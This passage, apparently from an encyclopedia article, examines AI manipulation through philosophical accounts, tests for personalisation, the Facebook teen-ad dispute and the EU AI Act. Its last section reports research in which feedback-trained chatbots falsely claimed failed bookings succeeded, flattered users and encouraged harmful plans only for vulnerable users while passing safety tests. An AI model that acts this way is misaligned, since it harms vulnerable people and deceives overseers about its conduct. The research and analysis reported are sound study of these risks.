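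Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This view accounts for nagging and sulking, but not for the kind of misdirection a conjuror uses, which puts no pressure on anyone. Most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

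Noggle suggested in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by causing a mistake, which would explain why people call both manipulation. Trickery causes a mistaken belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets someone to act against her own better judgement. For example, a parent might give in to a teenager's nagging and buy a phone while still thinking that he shouldn't. However, another parent who is nagged just as much might sensibly decide that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone.

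### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, accepts that manipulation is sometimes overt but argues that it is always careless. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reason for that person to do so. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because readers pictured someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan very carefully. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he applies the idea to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the story for its truth either.

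On this view, even a well-meaning person can manipulate, because manipulation depends on why she chose her method. The view fits software especially well. If a company tests twenty farewell messages and keeps the one after which the most users stay, it has chosen that message for its effect, and any good reason to stay that the message contains is there by chance.

Klenk's view may count too many influences as manipulative. A man chooses his interview suit for the impression it makes, and a cafeteria manager puts fruit on a particular shelf because it sells better there. Klenk could answer that the manager is drawing attention to something customers have reason to want, but if she would have used that shelf whether or not they had such a reason, she seems indifferent in his sense.

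Three cases show where the accounts disagree:

| Account | A chatbot openly begs a user to stay | A cafeteria puts fruit at eye level | A chatbot asks a lonely user a warm question to prolong her visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No, if customers can easily guess why | Yes, if she can't tell why it asked |
| Bypassing reason (loose version) | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Trickery | Yes, if guilt is out of place | No | Only if it misleads her, for example about its purpose |
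| Pressure | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Indifference | Yes, if it begs because begging works | Perhaps | Yes |

No account easily matches ordinary judgments about every case. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble one another to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that troubles people and asking whether it is objectionable. For the warm question, the troubling features are its concealed purpose and the use of her loneliness to achieve it.

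### Whether manipulation requires an intention

Iago intends to ruin Othello, but a social network can make its users angry without anyone there intending it. If manipulation requires an intention, a system that happens to learn an effective trick during training might not be manipulating anyone.

Even among people, it is disputed whether manipulation must be intended. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend the result and be reckless about how he gets it. A man who sulks until his wife cancels her plans may sincerely deny that he was manipulating her. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking for non-accidental influence, a broader class than intended influence. An algorithm that reliably shows people whatever keeps them scrolling influences them non-accidentally, regardless of what its makers intended.

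Carroll and colleagues wanted an account of manipulation that works even for systems whose designers never planned it. They describe four axes along which definitions differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Engineers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes. If arrows run from the system's action to the user's later state, and from that state to the system's later reward, the system can gain by changing the user. Its behaviour also depends on the period over which it maximises reward. In an invented example, a calm post earns 1 point today and leaves the reader as she was, so tomorrow's post also earns 1. An infuriating post earns only 0.5 today, but the reader comes back angry tomorrow and the system earns 2. A system that maximises today's points shows the calm post, but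 one that maximises the total for both days shows the infuriating post, because it leads to 2.5 points instead of 2.

An incentive to manipulate users doesn't by itself make a system manipulative, since the system may never discover how to do it. A system can also behave manipulatively without such an incentive. For example, a language model trained on novels that contain many guilt trips may produce one by imitation, even if nobody ever rewarded it for that.

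Intent, in the sense that Carroll and colleagues use, separates a fluke from a pattern. A system has it if we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers. One of the tests they discuss comes from Hal Ashton, who adapted it from criminal law. It says that a system intends a result if four conditions hold, which here apply to a chatbot that asks a question to prolong a session:

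1. It had alternatives. It could have said good night.
2. It can observe the result. The length of the session is in its data.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it. Longer sessions earn more reward.

The third condition is the hardest to check because a language model doesn't store its predictions in a form that engineers can easily read. It may also represent the world in concepts unlike ours, so engineers who examine its internal workings might not recognize a plan to influence someone's feelings.

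Another test, which Carroll and colleagues take from work by Kenton and others, is whether a system changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops producing a particular result. Suppose warm questions stop prolonging sessions and cliffhanger stories start to. If the system switches to stories, it is behaving as though it aimed for long sessions. If it keeps asking warm questions, they were probably just a habit. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also favour judging a system by whether it acts as if it intended to change someone. With this approach, testers don't have to settle what the system really wants, but they must be able to change the conditions, which outsiders usually can't do.

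Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The open guilt trip is evidence against this view too, and Franklin and colleagues cite it as a reason to treat covertness as only a useful indicator of manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users may be wrong about how a feed works, and asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

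To judge whether a system has harmed a user, we have to compare her with how she would otherwise have been. Comparing her with how she was before doesn't work, because people change anyway, and a good news service is supposed to change its readers' beliefs. Comparing her with how she would be without the system gives different answers depending on whether she would have had a chronological feed, a rival's feed or no feed at all. But if the definition of manipulation left out harm and counted every intended influence, it would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn.

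Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four axes into one definition, but some combinations are clearly worse than others. If a system has an incentive to keep lonely people talking, adapts its methods when they stop working, conceals what it is doing and leaves its users worse off, it is manipulative by any reasonable definition. People disagree about systems that meet only two or three of these conditions.

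### What a designer could have foreseen

It is often easier to examine the intentions of the people who built a system than those of the system itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes three ways to do this. One is to look at the product's stated purpose, which its designer directly intends. The companion app Replika, for example, promised users "an actual emotional connection", so its makers directly intended users to become attached to it.

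A designer may also intend an effect indirectly. Jeremy Bentham imagined a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit King William II. The hunter isn't aiming at the king, but he can't call the king's death an accident. In Krook's view, Replika's makers may similarly have indirectly intended to hold their users' attention for long periods, since giving someone an artificial friend is likely to do that.

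The weakest standard is negligence, which requires only that a reasonable designer would have foreseen the outcome. Someone who builds a feed to show interesting posts may not want users to withdraw from their friends, but could have predicted that some would. This standard becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. X's former head of product has said publicly that angry replies led the feed to show people more of what angered them, so other companies that reward replies can now be expected to foresee the same effect.

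Foreseeability is a good test of who is responsible for a harm, but not of whether an influence was manipulative. If a system invented a form of emotional blackmail that no reasonable person could have predicted, its designers would be blameless the first time, but its users would still have been manipulated. A designer can also foresee harm from something that isn't manipulative, such as an encyclopedia so absorbing that people lose sleep reading it.

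### The route through the emotions

Systems that monitor emotions raise a more specific worry, because emotions are part of how people decide. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A suitably designed AI system can manipulate a person's emotions and the behaviour that goes with them.
2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, in which a person checks her motives against her beliefs, desires and values.
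3. So such a system can manipulate her deliberation.
4. Her capacity for this kind of deliberation is what justifies calling her autonomous.
5. So such a system can restrict her autonomy.

Farina supports the second premise with two views of emotion. On the stronger view, a moral judgement is a feeling, and reasoning only justifies it afterwards, so whoever controls the feeling controls the judgement. On the weaker view, emotions make a person's values stand out to her, as when anger at a racist remark reminds her how much she cares about fairness. Someone who can produce emotions in her at will can then influence which values she acts on and, over time, which ones she regards as hers.

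In Farina's main example, a recommender system is tasked with increasing a woman's screen time. It has learned that she stays longer when she is angry, and it has learned which subjects make her angry because she once posted a furious comment that drew many replies. So it shows her another article on one of those subjects. She reads it, feels angry and starts typing, without knowing why the article appeared.

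Farina assumes that future systems will recognise emotions accurately, which present ones do poorly outside the laboratory. The example may not need that assumption. A system could learn directly that certain articles lead to long visits, without labelling the woman as angry, and it could use her screen time to check whether the method had worked. Emotion recognition would mainly help it choose the right moment and apply what it learned to new subjects.

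The argument's first premise is weaker because it already contains the word "manipulate". If we replace it with "influence", the argument shows only that an AI system can influence a person's deliberation through her emotions. Farina accepts that friends often do this too, and gives the example of someone who texts a friend an invitation to a morning run because the friend has said she would like to run more but not alone. Farina considers the recommender manipulative because the woman has no access to the reasons behind its choice and suffers an injustice as a result. Access to a person's emotions therefore makes it possible to manipulate her, but not every use of that access is manipulative.

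The second premise can even support emotional appeals. If feelings help people to see what matters, someone who feels nothing about a serious danger is deliberating badly. On Noggle's early account, an honest appeal evokes an emotion that fits the situation. The assistant might tell the woman that if she drives at six on four hours' sleep, she could fall asleep at the wheel and kill someone. This may frighten her, but moderate fear is the right response to a real risk. An assistant that described the crash in gory detail to get her offline would be trying to produce more fear than the risk warrants. Few people regard it as a trick to ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, though this also works on their feelings.

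A fitting emotion can still distort an unrelated decision. The woman's loneliness is appropriate to an empty flat at one in the morning, but it is irrelevant to whether a heavy blanket is worth its price. A system that offers her the blanket at that moment uses her loneliness to draw her attention away from what matters to the purchase, which Noggle would also count as a fault.

Honesty about emotions may be harder for a machine than for a friend. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that in ideal persuasion, people appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share. A friend who says "I'd be worried sick" about a danger can meet this condition, but a chatbot probably can't, so it would do better to describe the danger than to claim to be worried.

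### Whether there is a line at all

All of these accounts assume that manipulation differs in some principled way from good advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about how to stop very advanced AI from manipulating people, questions this. People's goals are partly unsettled, and almost anything others tell them, including plain facts, can change what they want. The essay argues that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends on whether we like it. Every desire has causes outside the person who has it, yet the distinction assumes that some choices begin with the person herself and others with a manipulator. The better an observer can predict how someone will respond to each possible remark, the harder it is to say which of her decisions are her own.

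The essay considers several ways to draw the line and finds fault with each:

- The system could avoid changing what people want, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. This would discourage it from teaching anyone the history of philosophy, as Max Harms, who suggested the rule as a stopgap, admits.
- It could move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Nobody knows whether such reflection has a definite result, or how to train a system to aim for it.
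- It could supply information without trying to bring about any particular desire. The essay finds this closest to ordinary thinking, but objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it, and that a change in beliefs tends to change desires too.

One commenter on the essay argued that any general intelligence must break problems into parts, and that the parts would need a way to avoid overwriting one another's goals. If so, there may be a natural concept of non-manipulation to discover. The argument doesn't establish what that concept is, and other commenters doubted that minds work this way.

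The sceptic is right that no formula separates all counsel from all manipulation. In the earlier example, a service converted Bob to conspiracy theories and a trainer nudged Diana off her sofa, but the numbers in the two cases were identical. The problem is worst when an influence slowly changes what a person cares about. If a companion app gradually makes a man prefer its company to his friends', he may approve of every step, and he could reject a judgement based on any of the accounts.

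Some cases are still clear even though the line is blurred. We can tell that faking a technical fault is manipulative and mentioning the time is not, without settling the nature of free will. Many objections to an influence also don't depend on the person's goals. The woman may have no settled view about whether to stay up, but it would still be objectionable for the assistant to lie to her about when the service closes, or to keep her talking for a reason it conceals.

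The essay's objection to neutral advice is also less serious for everyday matters than for the large scientific questions it addresses. An assistant can try hard to make the woman understand that four hours' sleep will slow her reactions, and still be built to gain nothing from whether she goes to bed. Her understanding is harder to separate from her decision when the subject is how she should live.

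Finally, an influence can be manipulative and still be justified. The encyclopedia describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say that he did the right thing, but that an honest method would have been better if he could have found one. He may not have had one, but an assistant trying to get a tired user to sleep nearly always does, since it can tell her the time and remind her of the drive.

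## Telling personalisation from manipulation

Personalisation means fitting a system's output to what it has learned or inferred about the individual user. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish personalisation from customisation, in which users choose the settings themselves. A pupil who picks a slower pace from a menu is customising her tutor. If the tutor slows down because it infers from camera footage that she is confused, it is personalising, and she may not know what has changed or why. Customisation is more transparent, but it takes effort, and people who lack time or technical confidence may never open the menu. Designers therefore have good reason to let a system infer what people need, as long as they can check that it doesn't also manipulate them.

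### Five tests

The rival accounts of manipulation suggest five questions about any design:

1. Disclosure: would the influence still work if the user knew about it?
2. Goal: whose goal determines what the system does?
3. Moment: does the system use its reading of the user to find out what would help her, or when she is least able to resist?
4. Reasons: can she still weigh what matters to the decision?
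5. Refusal: can she say no without paying for it?

An influence passes the disclosure test if it would still work after the system told the user its estimate and its purpose. A warm question fails if the disclosure would be "You seem lonely, so we are asking about your day to keep you here longer", because many users would leave. A distraction warning passes, because it works just as well on a driver who understands it. But some suspect influences also survive disclosure. In three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), pop-ups warned people about political advertisements fitted to their personality, yet the fitted messages kept an advantage. The test also rules out some innocent secrets, such as a surprise party.

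How much the user has to know also matters. The European Commission gives the example of a language course that uses subliminal techniques, meaning stimuli too faint or brief to notice. It does not regard the course as manipulative if the provider is open about the method and learners freely agree to it. The learners then know about the method in general, but not about each stimulus as it occurs.

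The goal test starts with what the developer has built the system to maximise. A music service and its listener both want her to enjoy the next song, but they may disagree about whether she should still be listening at midnight, so the test should look at what the service does then. Marketers increasingly set a single goal, such as a sale or a click, and let AI decide whom to reach and when, according to *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group. A commercial goal is not wrong in itself, since a baker who sells good bread for money does nothing wrong. A good goal also does not excuse every method, as with the assistant that fakes a technical fault to get its user to bed.

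A shop could apply the moment test to its own sales records. Suppose it shows a blanket to 1,000 people in an ordinary mood, and 20 buy it and 2 return it. It also shows the blanket to 1,000 similar people when they seem lonely, and 60 buy it and 30 return it. Waiting for loneliness brought 40 extra sales but 28 extra returns, which suggests that most of the extra buyers were just easier to persuade. If only 6 of the 60 had returned it, the return rate would have stayed at 10 per cent, and lonely people might have more use for a blanket. Returns are imperfect evidence, since many people keep things they regret buying. Need and weakness also often coincide, as when a hungry man is easy to sell a sandwich to because he needs one.

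The reasons test favours an assistant that mentions the early drive over one that conceals it. The test is too strict for music, jokes and a calm tone of voice, which change how people feel without giving them reasons. It can also be too lenient, because someone who hears only true stories of plane crashes can weigh them all and still know only one side.

In the refusal test, losing the benefit itself doesn't count as a penalty. A driver who switches off her distraction warning loses the warning, but a higher price, a bad mark or a companion app's message pleading with the user not to leave is a penalty because the company adds it. However, being free to refuse is little help to people who don't know there is anything to refuse, or whom the influence has already persuaded not to.

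### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six designs. It assumes that each system reads its user correctly and tells her no more than such services usually do.

| Case | Disclosure | Goal | Moment | Reasons | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor slows down when a pupil looks confused | Passes | Passes: her learning | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether she can turn off the camera |
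| A playlist matches the listener's mood | Passes | Mixed: her enjoyment and her listening time | Usually passes | Hardly applies | Passes: she can skip songs |
| An assistant reminds a tired user to sleep | Passes | Passes if the aim is her rest | Passes | Passes | Passes if she can dismiss it |
| An advertisement appears when a teenager feels insecure | Probably fails | Fails: a sale | Fails | Largely fails: insecurity crowds out other reasons | Partly passes: she can ignore the advertisement but not stop the monitoring |
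| A shop raises its price when a buyer seems eager | Fails | Fails: profit | Fails | Partly passes: she sees the price but not why it rose | Fails: she pays more or goes without |
| An assistant hides upsetting news | Fails | Passes: her peace of mind | Passes if she is fragile | Fails: she lacks the facts | Fails: she doesn't know what it has hidden |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the assistant that hides news. It is trying to help, and it responds to a real weakness without exploiting it, but it is paternalistic because it manages its user by concealing information from her. Most of the results would be reversed if she had asked it, on a calm afternoon, to keep war news from her after ten at night. She would then know about the filter, it would serve her own goal, and she could lift it at any time. But if her sister went into hospital at eleven, the assistant could not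 reasonably hide that under a request about war news.

The eager buyer is a less obvious case than the row of failures suggests. A shopkeeper could reply that the buyer sees the price, thinks the coat is worth it and buys it freely. Carpet sellers have long raised their prices when a tourist looks keen. But the tourist knows they are haggling and can pretend to be bored, whereas an online shopper generally assumes the price doesn't depend on how long she looks at the picture. Calling the scheme a discount doesn't solve the problem, because listing the coat at €60 and offering it for €50 to people who hesitate has the same result as listing it at €50 and adding €10 for people who don't.

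An influence like the playlist can work without giving reasons and still be harmless, because a listener who puts on music usually wants it to affect her mood. The influence is more doubtful if a man whose marriage has just ended gets only sad songs for weeks. The songs might comfort him, or they might keep him listening by keeping him sad, and only the moment test helps distinguish the two.

If a company sent a sleep reminder to save computing power, the reminder would fail the goal test and pass the rest. It would be self-interested but hardly manipulative, since it would tell the user something true that she could ignore. Practices that fail only the goal test are usually ordinary commerce. It is much worse to fail the disclosure test as well, as the advertisement and the price rise do, because the company then profits from something that works only while the user doesn't know about it.

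The tutor does best on these tests, but the result depends on it reading the pupil correctly. If it mistook a clever pupil's frown of concentration for a sign that she was struggling, she would get slower lessons without being manipulated. A design's effects can also depend on its physical form. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which a personalised robot tutor in the room produced greater learning gains than personalised tutors that were only a voice or on a screen. They warn that physical presence can also make a robot more persuasive, so a design that is harmless on a tablet may need testing again in a robot.

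### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The advertising case resembles an accusation that Facebook has denied since 2017. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a leaked 23-page Facebook document on how to target "moments when young people need a confidence boost", including when users as young as 14 felt worthless or insecure. Facebook confirmed the document was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document apparently described how the company could use posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity to work out when young people felt stressed. In University at Buffalo's *Facebook has ability to let advertisers know when teens feel ‘worthless.’* (2017), law professor Mark Bartholomew said the focus on fragile emotions was "crossing a line between trying to persuade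 people and manipulating them".

In its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the premise of the article misleading and said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that it had never used the analysis to target ads. It conceded that the research had bypassed its review process. According to International Business Times' *Facebook Ad Privacy*, Facebook also told Sky News that it was wrong to target young children in this way. That statement is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the company was apologising only for the research.

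Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, contradicted the denial under oath before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records her testimony that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like failures, and that it shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, that was taken as a good time to sell her a beauty product. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she called emotional targeting "widespread" throughout her years there. Meta, as the company is now called, had described her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives.

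Wynn-Williams's sworn testimony deserves weight because she was a senior insider, but she worked in policy, and the documents she cites do not settle the matter. One is marketing research from 2016 on how brands can "tap into emotions", and another is a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from social network use. Neither shows that an advertisement reached a particular teenager because she felt low. Facebook admits that it did the research and shared it with an advertiser, but what advertisers could do with individual teenagers' moods remains in dispute.

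Even if Facebook's reply is entirely true, the ethical problem remains. WARC, a marketing information service, quotes this finding from the document: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements". A cosmetics company that read this could choose to advertise to all teenagers on Tuesdays because they feel least sure of themselves then, without using an emotional targeting tool or data about any one girl.

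Newer advertising systems make such denials even less informative. Kopp argues that a system that learns who is most likely to respond to which approach is in effect assessing susceptibility, whatever the company calls it. It can make this judgement instantly, act on it and keep no record. If girls who have just deleted a selfie buy more make-up, a system that maximises sales could learn to show them advertisements at that moment, even if nobody had defined a category called "insecure". Kopp also found that seven of nine large technology companies were confirmed or likely to be putting advertisements in AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both.

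In 2021 Facebook and Instagram said they would stop letting advertisers target under-18s by their interests (Fortune, 2021). That commitment concerns what teenagers like rather than when they are vulnerable. To find out whether a platform exploits that vulnerability, a regulator would have to compare the advertisements teenagers see after signs of distress with those they see at other times.

### What EU law prohibits

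The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
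3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the second condition broadly. A technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intended it, for example because the system learned it in training. But incidental manipulation does not count, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions against any likely serious harm. The ban can also cover an influence that people notice but cannot resist. This interpretation avoids two of the philosophers' disputes, over whether manipulation requires human intent and whether it must be completely hidden.

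For the third condition, authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. The Commission also lets them consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for systems that read emotions, because a message that fits one person's weakness might overwhelm that person without affecting the average member of the group.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that take advantage of people whose age, disability or social or economic circumstances, such as extreme poverty, make them vulnerable. Everyone under 18 counts as a child. This ban too requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because these vulnerabilities already limit it. Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities,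 since the Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely. The woman who writes to her assistant at one in the morning would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A companion app that makes people so dependent that it may lead to suicidal behaviour could reach the threshold. An app that uses a humanlike manner and emotion recognition to hold people's attention does not reach it if the app is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. Dependence builds up slowly, so for months an app can seem to fall below the threshold.

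### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the bans do not cover. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system's aims must be open, its information must be relevant and accurate, and users must be free to evaluate that information and decide for themselves. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

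Two of the Commission's examples concern emotion recognition. In one, a system openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support, which the Commission considers persuasion. In the other, a system secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy, which it considers manipulation. The two systems differ on the tests of disclosure, goal and moment. The Commission's emphasis on free and informed choice resembles the tests of reasons and refusal.

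The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, such as data protection rules, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. This gives companies some certainty, but compliance is weak evidence that a practice isn't manipulative. A company can give a teenager every required notice about her data and still show her a beauty advertisement when she feels worst.

### Failing the tests but escaping the ban

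The law differs from the five tests mainly in its harm threshold. A shop that charges an eager buyer €2 extra does what the Commission calls manipulation, but €2 is hardly a significant harm. If the shop does this to ten million people, it collects €20 million. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also requires that the effect on individuals be material in each case, so the ban probably still doesn't apply. Secretly raising the price of essential insurance for people who can barely afford it would be more likely to meet the threshold.

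Political messages raise the same problem of scale. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small effects in four studies of messages matched to people's personalities. In a simulation based on those studies, better matching pushed an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 past the midpoint of a five-point scale for rating the message, which does not mean that they changed their vote. A shift of that size could still matter in a close election, although hardly any single voter could point to a significant harm.

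The advertisement to an insecure teenager might or might not be banned, depending on the product. Her age brings her within the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but an advertisement for lip gloss is unlikely to do her significant harm. Repeatedly advertising diet pills to a girl who has just deleted photographs of her body could well contribute to an eating disorder, so only that advertising is likely to fall under the ban, even though the method is the same and fails the tests in both cases. Similarly, the ban does not cover an assistant that hides a celebrity's death from its user, but it might cover one that hides an evacuation warning.

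The mood playlist falls outside as well. The Commission gives a nearly identical example and adds that the service should avoid playing too many depressing songs. More surprisingly, it allows a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Even with a good goal, the chatbot fails the disclosure test if its users do not know about the techniques.

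There are reasons to set the threshold high: the fines are severe, the Commission wants the bans read narrowly, and banning every small manipulation would require officials to judge millions of trivial messages. Other laws can deal with some of the manipulation that falls below the threshold. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, so the shop with the eager buyer might break that law even though the AI Act's ban doesn't cover it.

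The law can prohibit the tutor even when it passes the tests. If a school requires pupils to use a tutor that infers confusion from their faces, the tutor probably breaks the separate ban on emotion recognition in education, even if every pupil learns more. A tutor that slows down after three wrong answers could lawfully give much the same help, because it doesn't need to read anyone's face.

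## What systems trained on users' reactions have been found to do

Training a chatbot on users' reactions, such as presses of a thumbs-up button, makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned approval. The chatbot can therefore learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed. Researchers have trained models this way in simulations, examined what commercial chatbots tell their users, and measured how flattering or manipulative replies affect people.

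### Finding the 2 per cent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model answered a batch of messages, and a second language model, playing the users, rated the answers. The researchers then trained the first model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

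The model developed harmful habits within a few rounds of training. It learned to say that a ticket had been booked when the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the disadvantages. It learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence.

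In those first runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users. Some had a written background implying they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans while advising everyone else appropriately.

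Simple arithmetic explains why training has this result. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and 2 approve only of encouragement:

- Honest advice for everyone earns 98 approvals.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 2 approvals.
- Honest advice for the 98 and encouragement for the 2 earns 100 approvals.

A model trained on users' ratings gets the highest ratings by tailoring its advice to each user, as long as it can distinguish vulnerable users from others. It can learn to do this without instructions to look for weakness. Its answers vary slightly at random, and some variations get better ratings from people with a certain kind of background. Each round of training then makes the model more likely to give those people that kind of answer. This happened even when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

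Ordinary tests can miss this because the model behaves well with testers who don't resemble vulnerable users. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone. Second, they had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data before each round. This worked better in some settings, but some borderline therapy conversations got past the filter, and the model could still learn from them to encourage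 harm. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not show how a model reaches its answer, but a reviewer who trusted it would have concluded that the model mostly meant well.

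The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward, so the results can't show how many real users reward harmful advice. The researchers reply that a few such users are enough. The models were small by today's standards, but similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting its release.

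OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it now regards as a mistake. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. The company suspects that users' ratings helped weaken its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. But it had changed several other things at once, including how the model used memory, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

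Researchers at Meta later analysed three large collections of people's comparisons of chatbots' answers to see whether people generally prefer the flattering ones (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). In the collection with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user's claim was true.

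How much raters favoured agreeable answers depended heavily on who they were and what they were asked to do. When a user made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators in a project that recruited people from five countries to study diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. So a model trained on human ratings will not inevitably learn to flatter, and developers can make flattery less likely by choosing carefully whom to ask and what to ask about.

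Developers also use AI models to rate answers, and the criteria can accidentally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write criteria for 20 values, including empathy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised answers that challenged them. When the researchers trained a small model on criteria like these, it wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 per cent of test cases on average, against 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they expected problems from them, and values picked at random had no consistent effect.

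### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written a post about a quarrel. Reddit readers had judged the post's writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

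The table gives the difference between people who received flattering answers and people who received critical ones.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
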